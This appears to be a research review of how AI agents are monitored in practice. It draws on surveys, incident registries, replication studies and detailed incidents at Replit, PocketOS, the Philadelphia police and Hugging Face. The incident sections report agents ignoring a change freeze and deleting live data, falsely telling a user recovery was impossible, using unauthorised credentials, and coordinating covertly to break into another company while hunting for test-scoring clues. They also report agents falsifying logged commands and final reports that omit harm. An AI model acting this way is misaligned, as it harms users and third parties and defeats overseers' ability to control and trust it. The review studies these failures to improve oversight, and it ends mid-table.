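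*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must assess agents while they run, because reviews of finished work miss errors and full testing of multi-step agents costs too much for most companies. The developers in the interviews tended instead to check the work at the end. That is defensible for unreleased code, which they can still reject, but much harder to defend for payments.

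### What a model provider can see

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' programs use to access its models. Claude classified each call based on its context. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

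The 73% is probably too high. Anthropic's researchers checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude had sometimes marked calls as involving a human when none was involved. But customers may review an agent's work in systems that Anthropic can't observe, which would make the figure too low. Human involvement fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

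The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those calls came from agents without safeguards, and the 20% of calls without an apparent safeguard could include all of them. The sample also consists of calls rather than tasks, so a coding agent that edits hundreds of files counts for far more than an agent that pays one refund. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls. In the invented refund example, two of the four tool calls, the payment and the email, are irreversible.

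A provider sees many companies' agents but only part of what each one does. Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into one session, and it can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders goes through.

These figures describe how customers use agents, not how well Anthropic monitors its own. To judge a developer's monitoring, outsiders would need to know what share of agent activity it covers, how long alerts wait for review, how many alerts there are, and how many prove correct. Anthropic's study includes none of these figures. Each matters separately, since full coverage is of little use if alerts wait a day for a reviewer. According to Salerno and colleagues, OpenAI describes logging what its coding agent Codex does and limiting where it can act. That design is sensible, but outsiders would still need figures on coverage, delay and alerts to judge the monitoring.

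### Why practitioners find monitoring hard

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring, which apply to AI systems in general. The examples here come from the invented shop.

| Category | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Do refunds reach the customers who complained? |
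| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Does the refund tool respond? |
| Human factors | Whether people can understand and use the system well | Do customers understand what the agent has promised? |
| Security | Whether attackers can manipulate or misuse it | Can a message trick the agent into paying? |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and rules | Does the agent tell customers that it is AI? |
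| Large-scale impacts | Whether it has wider effects on people | Do wrong refunds harm one group of customers more than others? |

A company can do well in one category and have nothing in another.

Judging by how Rao and colleagues describe the discussions, participants most wanted trusted standards. One participant found it "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Common tools are hard to build because what to measure depends on what the agent is used for. For example, a rule that compares two account numbers is useful for refunds but not for an agent that writes code.

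Another obstacle is that a system's parts often run on different machines and keep separate logs. Collecting more data can also conflict with customers' privacy.

Participants also described thorough monitoring as expensive, especially for long agent tasks, and human review adds to the cost. They had trouble hiring qualified staff, and some pointed out that a supplier has little reason to build monitoring features that customers won't pay for. Other barriers they named were the rapid rollouts and competitive pressure described earlier.

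Participants asked who is responsible for fixing incidents and who can act once a problem is found. The shop's analyst faced the same questions on Friday evening.

A qualitative study like this can identify problems that a questionnaire would miss and explain how they arise, but it can't show how common they are. Ten remarks about cost may come from ten companies with the same difficulty or from one discussion. The workshops also asked specifically about gaps, barriers and concerns, which gave participants less reason to describe monitoring that works.

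The findings also depend on who took part. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants said they were academic researchers, and about 42 said they worked for companies that deploy or distribute AI systems, though people could choose more than one role. The review included only papers released by June 2025, so it doesn't cover what companies have learned from running agents since then.

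### Where builders and executives disagree

Both groups report incomplete records and late checks. Nearly half the leaders in EMA's survey could not easily produce a full audit trail for an agent, and more than half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents wanted such records. Most security professionals in the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey described periodic monitoring, and many developers wait until an agent has finished before checking its work. Unclear responsibility also came up in the NIST workshops and Splunk's survey.

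Executives and builders seem to disagree about the importance of governance. Executives often describe it as urgent, but only 3% of the builders who ranked their challenges for Pan and colleagues put transparency and governance first, against 38% for technical performance. Only 29 people answered, so the 3% is one person. The question was also about the difficulties of developing and operating agents, and an engineer may see governance as someone else's job, which leaves it undone if managers assume the engineers are handling it.

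Gravitee's survey suggests that about half of agents go unmonitored, while Anthropic found a person involved in up to 73% of tool calls. Both could be true of the same company, because the first figure is a share of agents and the second is a share of tool calls. Suppose a company has five coding agents, which developers supervise and which make 95% of its tool calls, and five small scripts that run at night with nobody watching. Half its agents are unmonitored, but people are involved in 95% of the calls. The scripts could still do the most damage if they had access to payments.

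Each kind of evidence also misses different people and agents.

| Evidence | Who or what it covers | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Executive surveys | Managers and security leaders | Daily practice, and agents that managers don't know about |
| Pan and colleagues | Teams with agents in use that agreed to take part | Failed projects and companies that keep their systems secret |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues; Salerno and colleagues | Software practitioners who supervise their own agents | Agents that serve customers without a supervisor |
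| Anthropic | Users of one company's models | Agents on other models, and human review outside its service |
| Rao and colleagues | Workshop participants and published papers | Most experience with agents since mid-2025 |

None of these studies include customers, although a customer like Joan Martin may be the first to notice that a refund never arrived. Unregistered agents are also hard to study. Anthropic's sample probably includes some, because an agent can send requests to a model without appearing in its company's inventory. But tool calls alone don't show which agents are unregistered, or whether anyone at the company knows they are running.

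## Incidents reported in detail

First-hand accounts of four incidents in 2025 and 2026 make it possible to follow a single failure from the first mistake to the repair. Surveys and usage data, which count incidents and approvals, don't provide that detail. The accounts mostly describe what the agent was supposed to do, what access it had and who had approved that access, what it did, who noticed and how soon, what limited the damage, and what changed afterwards.

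In the Replit and PocketOS incidents, customers were using commercial coding agents on systems that held live data. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and the break-in at Hugging Face came from AI companies' own testing and internal work but affected outsiders.

### Replit: a freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, built an application with Replit's coding agent and described the work on X as he went. The agent could write code and change the application's database. Lemkin approved this access by using the product as Replit designed it. Replit did not yet automatically separate development data from live data, so a mistake during development could destroy real records.

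After more than a week, Lemkin declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin suspected the loss when he came back for his next session, and the agent confirmed it when he asked. It also told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

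The false statement could have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have started rebuilding records he could have restored in minutes. With a list of available backups taken straight from the database system, he would not have had to rely on the agent's answer.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development and live databases automatically. He also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. Both changes remove the agent's ability to do such damage, whereas the freeze depended on the model following an instruction. Lemkin concluded that users of such tools had no way to enforce a freeze.

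Lemkin and Masad agree that the agent deleted live data and that a backup existed. The account of the deletion is reliable because Masad had strong reason to dispute it if he could. It is much less clear why the agent ran the command, although researchers have since recreated the situation in a laboratory.

### PocketOS: a token in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how the company lost its live database on Friday 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

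To do this, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live data and the backups, which Railway stored on the same volume.

Nobody at PocketOS had decided that the agent could delete live data. The company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it worked for every operation on the account. According to Crane, Railway offered no way to limit a token to one operation or one environment, though customers had asked for this for years. An agent inventory could have correctly listed the agent as a coding assistant for the test environment without recording what else it could access.

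Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The request to Railway, with its token and volume number, is better evidence than the agent's own account, which Crane treats as a confession.

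Crane noticed quickly and publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But more than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Most of the harm to the rental firms came from the slow recovery.

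Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later recovered the data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the Railway customer docrocket-mad writes, citing Railway's own post, that the data came from off-site disaster backups, which Railway keeps whether or not customers set up their own. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway announced that customers can now undo any deletion within 48 hours. Deletions made on its website already had that delay, but deletions requested by software had bypassed it. Railway was also working on making tokens easier to restrict.

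Railway could have learned of the danger eleven days before PocketOS lost its data. On 13 April, another customer lost a database volume through the same kind of request, according to the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. The thread doesn't establish that an agent was involved, but neither deletion had a delay before it took effect.

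### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the model had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Police officials confirmed the submission, according to Hutchinson's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

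The page asks the public for information about murders, so the obvious example task is to submit a tip. The model may therefore have done roughly what it was assigned, and the mistake was to let it do so on a real form. Anthropic had given it live internet access, and the setup didn't require a person to review submissions before they were sent. A rule that the model could fill in forms but not submit them would have prevented the tip.

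Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened, according to reports collected by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. It told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the submission. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic was lucky that the tip was marked as spam and apparently didn't divert any detectives. A more convincing tip might have sent officers to question an innocent person.

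Anthropic did add monitoring during those 81 days. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also scanned transcripts of recent internal evaluations for similar behaviour. But the scan covered unreleased models, and Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025. Haiku 4.5 was also meant to have internet access, so a search for escapes would probably have missed the tip even if it had included that transcript.

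On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes other cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was a much blunter measure than better monitoring, but it was sensible because Anthropic had just learned how long it can take to notice a mistake.

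### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its commercial products. The incident is therefore poor evidence about the typical business agent, but it is unusually good evidence about monitoring because three organisations published detailed accounts of it.

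Each agent worked alone in a sandbox without direct internet access and had to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. The agents could install software from an internal package store, and many shared one login for it. Some tasks were impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

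Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conducted the outside investigation for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the package store as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their recorded reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, so they could pass tasks they couldn't solve.

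OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice where this was heading.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
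|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to the evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | The package store had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator rights | OpenAI rebuilt the store, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
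| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The alert on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's monitoring never identified the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff made the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The entry for 27 June supports the conclusion that OpenAI failed to act, since the tool worked and the people who investigated found the right source. OpenAI says the leaders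 responsible for incident response did not know in early July how significant the message board was.

Hugging Face found the intruders first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company cut off access on Monday 13 July, closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

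Hugging Face's staff also had trouble reading the evidence. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an openly available model on its own machines. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. Hugging Face had stored the rest but couldn't read it without more work.

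Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply before anyone cut off access, so something besides the response limited the damage. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators they identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July, but they don't know why.

OpenAI shut down the internal research model behind most of the attack, along with others of the same family, and removed the package store from the test environment. It is extending automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluations, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags a concern. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, a rule that would have made more difference on 27 June than another alert.

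### How long each incident took to notice

The Hugging Face break-in needs two rows, because the victim and the company running the agents learned of it a week apart.

| Incident | Detection time | Who noticed | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Unclear, found at the user's next session | The user | A rollback that the agent had said would fail |
| PocketOS | Under 10 minutes | The founder | The hosting company's separate backups |
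| Philadelphia | More than two months | Anthropic | The tip ended up marked as spam |
| Hugging Face, at the victim | At most about 58 hours | Alert-sorting software and security staff | Many runs had ended, then staff cut off access |
| Hugging Face, at OpenAI | About nine days | Staff following up an alert about other activity | Nothing at OpenAI, since the attack was over |

Both periods start with the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data, at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July in OpenAI's timeline. The 58 hours end with the last action that Hugging Face recovered, at 14:14 on Monday. Staff must have known by then. The nine days end on 20 July.

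Faster detection did not mean less harm in these cases. Crane knew within minutes and his customers still lost a weekend's work, while the Philadelphia tip went unnoticed for months and apparently harmed nobody. The outcome depended mostly on whether someone could undo the action or it happened to fail.

### Which incidents monitoring could have shortened

No alert could have saved PocketOS's database, because the volume was gone within ten seconds. The same is probably true at Replit, where one command did the damage. The changes both companies made afterwards, a separate database and a delay before deletion, work even if nobody is watching. Good records could have helped with the recovery. Lemkin needed a reliable list of backups, and Crane needed to hear from Railway on Friday that another copy existed.

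An agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server about eleven and a half hours after the first leak. According to noze, the agents gained administrator rights over several internal clusters six and a half hours later, at 22:43 that evening. A responder who understood the first leak by Saturday lunchtime could have prevented most of the intrusion.

It is less clear whether anyone could have understood the attack that early. SANS, a security training organisation, describes the early reconnaissance as weak signals that each fell below the threshold for escalation. noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together in time, which is also a failure of monitoring.

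OpenAI had far longer, with two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the first leak at Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tuned its searches after it knew what to look for, and it hasn't published how many false alarms the system raises. The people paged might also have let the evaluation continue, judging by what happened on 27 June.

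Monitoring could have cut the delay in the Philadelphia case from 81 days to one, though it could not have retracted the tip. Anthropic would have needed someone to read a daily list of every form its models had submitted to outside websites. A message to a murder tip line would be easy to notice on that list. If models submit thousands of forms a day, the list would be long, but the company would also have a stronger reason to block submissions by default.

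### What published cases leave out

Two Railway customers had data deleted in April. The first loss, on 13 April, produced a short support thread. Crane's post about the second, at PocketOS on 24 April, drew wide coverage, and within days Railway had recovered the data and changed how deletion works. Anyone collecting incidents from the news would have missed the first loss.

Quiet failures are missing for a more basic reason: they can look like successes. A refund to the wrong James Martin is harder to notice than a missing database, which is obvious to whoever next opens the application. Wu's silent failures are on record only because Wu ran the system, looked for them and published them. As with the surveys, the detection times in the table are therefore probably shorter than those of agent failures in general. The four cases also can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because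 nobody counted the tasks that went well.

Most of the accounts also come from people with something at stake. Crane was in a dispute with two suppliers and had contacted lawyers when he wrote his account. He spends far more words on Cursor and Railway than on why his company had left a working token where an agent could find it. Hugging Face's first statement credited its software with linking the signals that exposed the attack. Its later timeline, as noze summarises it, acknowledges that the signals were not linked while the attack was under way. Both can be true if the software linked them late, but the first statement is more flattering to the company.

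An outside investigation can correct such accounts. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes the motive in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents cared more about the scoring. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool calls that agents had falsified, so the record showed a different command from the one that had run. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The reports may cover different attempts or different logs. The falsified entries were small tests and easy to spot, but they strongly support keeping a second record in a system that the agent can't reach.

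METR's independence had limits too. OpenAI set the period under investigation, kept the right to remove non-public information, and excluded its own response and the effectiveness of its safeguards from the scope. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues disclose all this and add that they were conscious of not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for investigators to get the kind of access that the US agency investigating plane crashes has, by law if necessary.

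The volume of evidence was another obstacle. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed any.

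## Incident catalogues and controlled replications

Accounts of single incidents, like those from Replit and PocketOS, can't show whether a different safeguard would have prevented the loss. Incident catalogues collect hundreds of reports so researchers can look for patterns. In a controlled replication, researchers rebuild an incident on their own machines and remove its suspected cause to see whether the harm stops.

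### How the Agent Incident Registry chose its records

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects agent failures and security flaws that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including older incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Each candidate needed an accessible web page with a quotation that established the event. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

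A quotation proves only that a source made a claim. One curator settled the labels, and a second person who could see those labels checked all 487 records. This catches mistakes but can't show whether two people labelling the records separately would agree. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

Most of the records involve no actual harm. For example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented a real leak of customer data. The registry classes this as a demonstration and the Replit deletion as real harm.

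| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure in which no attacker was involved | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved real harm. That share depends heavily on how many flaws security researchers publish. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Excluding these records raises the share to 31%.

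### Why 8% and 54% are not failure rates

Among the same 336 records, real harm appears in 8% of those about assistants, which respond to a user's requests, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. The two groups of records came to light in different ways, so this gap does not establish that autonomy makes agents almost seven times as dangerous.

| How the records came to light | Assistants: records with harm | Fully autonomous agents: records with harm |
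|---|---|---|
| Attacks and failures in actual use | 6 of 7 | 30 of 33 |
| Reported flaws and demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 2 of 26 |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Events from actual use nearly always involve harm, which is usually why they were reported, while demonstrations hardly ever do. Demonstrations and reported flaws make up 92% of the records on assistants but 44% of those on fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry so that each group had the same mix of record types, 42% of the records on assistants and 45% of those on fully autonomous agents involved harm.

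Even the adjusted figures can't be used as failure rates, because the registry omits tasks completed without trouble and nobody knows how many of these there were for either kind of agent. Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but this kind of evidence can't establish whether it does.

The registry also can't show whether monitored agents do less harm. The sources for 390 of the 487 records contain nothing on how any safeguard performed, and the team could not establish the agent's level of tool access for any of the records.

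### How failures change as people step back

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked at what the people around an agent could see, stop or undo. They took 695 incidents from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, and sorted the failures into 12 kinds. They rated autonomy as low if a person took part in each contribution the agent made, and high if the agent acted on its own in between.

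| Stage | Failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | People don't know that it is an AI, or what role it has | 63 | 25 |
| | People can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| | People can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| | People can't easily pause or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| | The agent goes beyond what the user asked | 170 | 91 |
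| When something goes wrong | Nobody notices the error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| | People see the error too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop the agent or take over fails | 25 | 17 |
| | Nobody can undo or repair the harm | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts from its role | 43 | 13 |
| | Old permissions extend to new activities | 16 | 28 |
| | People come to depend on the agent | 49 | 5 |

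An incident can appear in several rows of the table. People saw the error too late to stop it in 1% of low-autonomy incidents and 22% of high-autonomy ones, the largest rise in any row. In one of these incidents, PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

Other failures are about as common at low and high autonomy but have different consequences. Agents exceeded the user's request in 38% of incidents at both levels. At low autonomy, a student asked an image tool for a more professional portrait, and it lightened her skin. At high autonomy, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on the user's card.

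Noticing a failure helps only if the controls work. A director at Meta watched an agent built with the OpenClaw software delete her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

Approval steps can also fail. An agent may skip them, the one dangerous operation may not require approval, or people may approve requests without reading them. In one of the incidents, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes.

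Wang, Zhu and colleagues caution that the counts cover publicised incidents and don't measure how common each failure is. Their definition of an agent also includes Amazon's Alexa speakers and Tesla's Autopilot, which are very different from a refund agent. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so the differences between autonomy levels may partly reflect newer products. The share of incidents in which nobody noticed the error in time falls from 25% at low autonomy to 16% at high autonomy, perhaps only because journalists rarely hear about an autonomous agent's unnoticed mistakes.

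The researchers also checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 relevant incidents. This suggests they missed about 230 in all, although none of the 23 needed a new category.

### Early news and late discoveries

Incident catalogues can preserve mistakes from early news reports. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, attributes "permanent data loss" to Replit's agent in a passage marked as AI-generated, but the user restored the data with a rollback. Counting permanent losses from such entries would give the wrong total.

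Users' complaints reflect daily work more closely than news stories do. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) started with 16,586 problem reports that users posted on the public pages of 13 AI coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures in ordinary use, rating 326 of them high or critical in severity. Agents ran unauthorised destructive commands in 134 cases, bypassed access limits in 100, and claimed without evidence to have done something in 86.

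One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose an enterprise database at $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Nobody attacked the agent and every command succeeded, but an alert on monthly spending would have revealed the mistake within weeks.

### How ROGUE-AI tests a reported cause

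Each of these collections relies on someone's account of why an agent failed. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tests such accounts with a system called ROGUE-AI. AI agents from several companies carry out most of the testing, and ordinary code determines whether harm occurred.

1. Agents search for incident reports and compare each with the most detailed source they can open. Of 253 incidents, 76 needed a correction and two conflicted with their sources. In one of the two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation found human error.
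2. Another agent writes the report as a claim with five parts: the task, the environment, the hazard, the harmful action and the harm.
3. A builder makes two offline copies of the environment with invented data. One contains the hazard, and the other, the control, lacks only the hazard.
4. A model from a different company reviews the build. Code also runs a deliberately reckless script in both copies, which must cause the harm in the first and never in the control.
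5. The models under test carry out the task several times in each copy. After each session, code inspects the files, database rows, payments or sent emails for the harm.

The result is the difference between two probabilities:

τ_M = Pr(h | do(H)) − Pr(h | do(¬H))

Here M is the model, h is the harm and H is the hazard. The first term is the probability of harm when the researchers put the hazard in place, and the second is the probability when they leave it out. The "do" means the researchers set the hazard themselves, whereas organisations in EY's survey chose their own controls and tasks. In a rebuild the task stays the same, so a difference in harm must come from the hazard or from chance.

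The Replit report becomes this claim:

| Part | Replit rebuild |
|---|---|
| Task | Fix a broken search in a demo application |
| Environment | A code repository under a freeze on changes |
| Hazard | Tests that use the live database |
| Harmful action | Running the tests to check the fix |
| Harm | Loss of 1,206 live records |

In the control sessions, the same tests used a temporary database. Across the five models, agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions where the tests shared the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Sharing the live database therefore raised the estimated probability of harm by about 50 percentage points.

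That average covers large differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records, even in 60 repeated sessions, so its estimate is 0 − 0 = 0. Two commercial coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, asked for permission because of the freeze and did no damage in three sessions each.

The rebuild shows that a shared database is enough for some agents to destroy live data while doing ordinary work, but it can't show why Replit's agent ran its command in July 2025. The public accounts don't explain this either, and the researchers appear to have run the tests to fill that gap.

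### What the 108 rebuilds found

Wang, Alam and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and reproduced the reported harm in 89% of them. That figure includes harm that only older models caused and harm that occurred only after the researchers revised the replication.

| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
| At least one of the five main models caused the harm | 57 |
| Only older or weaker models caused it | 23 |
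| A model caused it after the researchers revised the rebuild | 16 |
| No model caused it | 12 |

These 57 replications, 53% of the total, are more informative about models that companies might deploy in 2026. In 32 of them, the difference from the control was too large to attribute to chance.

The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and one of 549 without it. These rates don't apply to everyday work, because every rebuild places a known hazard in the agent's path.

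On the 63 replications that the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 could run, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but this evidence comes from only one. Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. A company would therefore usually prevent more harm by removing a hazard than by switching to another of the five models.

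A replication of the Kiro incident produced no harm. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls for the original outage, according to news coverage that Wang, Alam and colleagues cite. The replication doesn't settle the dispute over the cause, because reports of such incidents describe the destructive command but little of what led up to it.

### Ordinary mistakes contain no attack to detect

Of the 72 eligible incidents in which agents caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. Agents mostly acted on the wrong target, such as a live database they mistook for a test copy, or took a drastic step that nobody had to confirm. Only two of the 72 were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text the agent reads. In contrast, 88 of 89 demonstrations by researchers involved an attacker.

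Safety tests can have the same bias. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a test set with 1,054 cases, and found that every case contains an attacker's instruction. A company that runs only tests like these won't learn how its agent behaves when nobody is attacking it.

The same applies to monitoring in live use. A program that scans for hidden instructions would find nothing wrong with the refund to James Martin. Joan Martin's message was honest, the search results were genuine, and the agent was allowed to make the payment. Comparing the two accounts would still catch the error.

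Attacks still matter. In the rebuilds, malicious tools and add-ons that users had installed caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, more than any other cause. The figure of 62 of 72 comes from public reports, which may miss successful thefts because thieves have good reason to stay unnoticed. The finding supports adding checks for ordinary mistakes while keeping the checks for attacks.

What a model writes often does little to reveal ordinary mistakes. Wang, Alam and colleagues had another model examine 164 harmful sessions by two of the agents. In 64, the agent had read something that revealed the hazard but never named the hazard before acting. By contrast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly that they were leaving their assigned tasks. Monitoring a model's reasoning may therefore work much better against deliberate misconduct than against mistakes the model doesn't recognise.

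The agents' final messages were also unreliable. In harmful sessions, 77 of 136 final messages from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm, as did 18 of 49 from GPT-5.6-luna.

### Which safeguards reduced the harm

The researchers tested hazard warnings on the replications where each model caused harm most often, in 85% to 98% of sessions. They added a note to each tool result that stated the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would delete the live database. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of 40 sessions, and the other models did so in at most 62% of theirs. The harm rate was 83% to 98% with an unrelated note of the same length, and 58% to 82% with a note that stated the hazard but not its consequence.

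Someone has to know about a hazard before software can warn of it, and a company that knows its tests wipe live data should change the tests rather than add a warning. Warnings are more useful when code can detect a hazard as it arises. For example, whenever the shop's order search finds two customers, it could add a note that a refund to the wrong one would send money to a stranger.

Restating the rule in the user's message worked less well, and harm remained at 67% to 80%. In a rebuild of the first step of the Hugging Face incident, a prompt told agents not to message other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents that couldn't finish their task posted on a shared message board. In a separate version whose configuration listed a read-only service instead of the board, none of 70 agents posted. This supports OpenAI's decision to remove the shared package store from its test environment.

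The researchers also ran about half of the replications with safeguards taken from the incident reports or the suppliers' fixes. For some of these, they built a second version to bypass the safeguard. The totals below combine results from the five models.

| Safeguard | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions when the rebuild tried to get round it |
|---|---|---|
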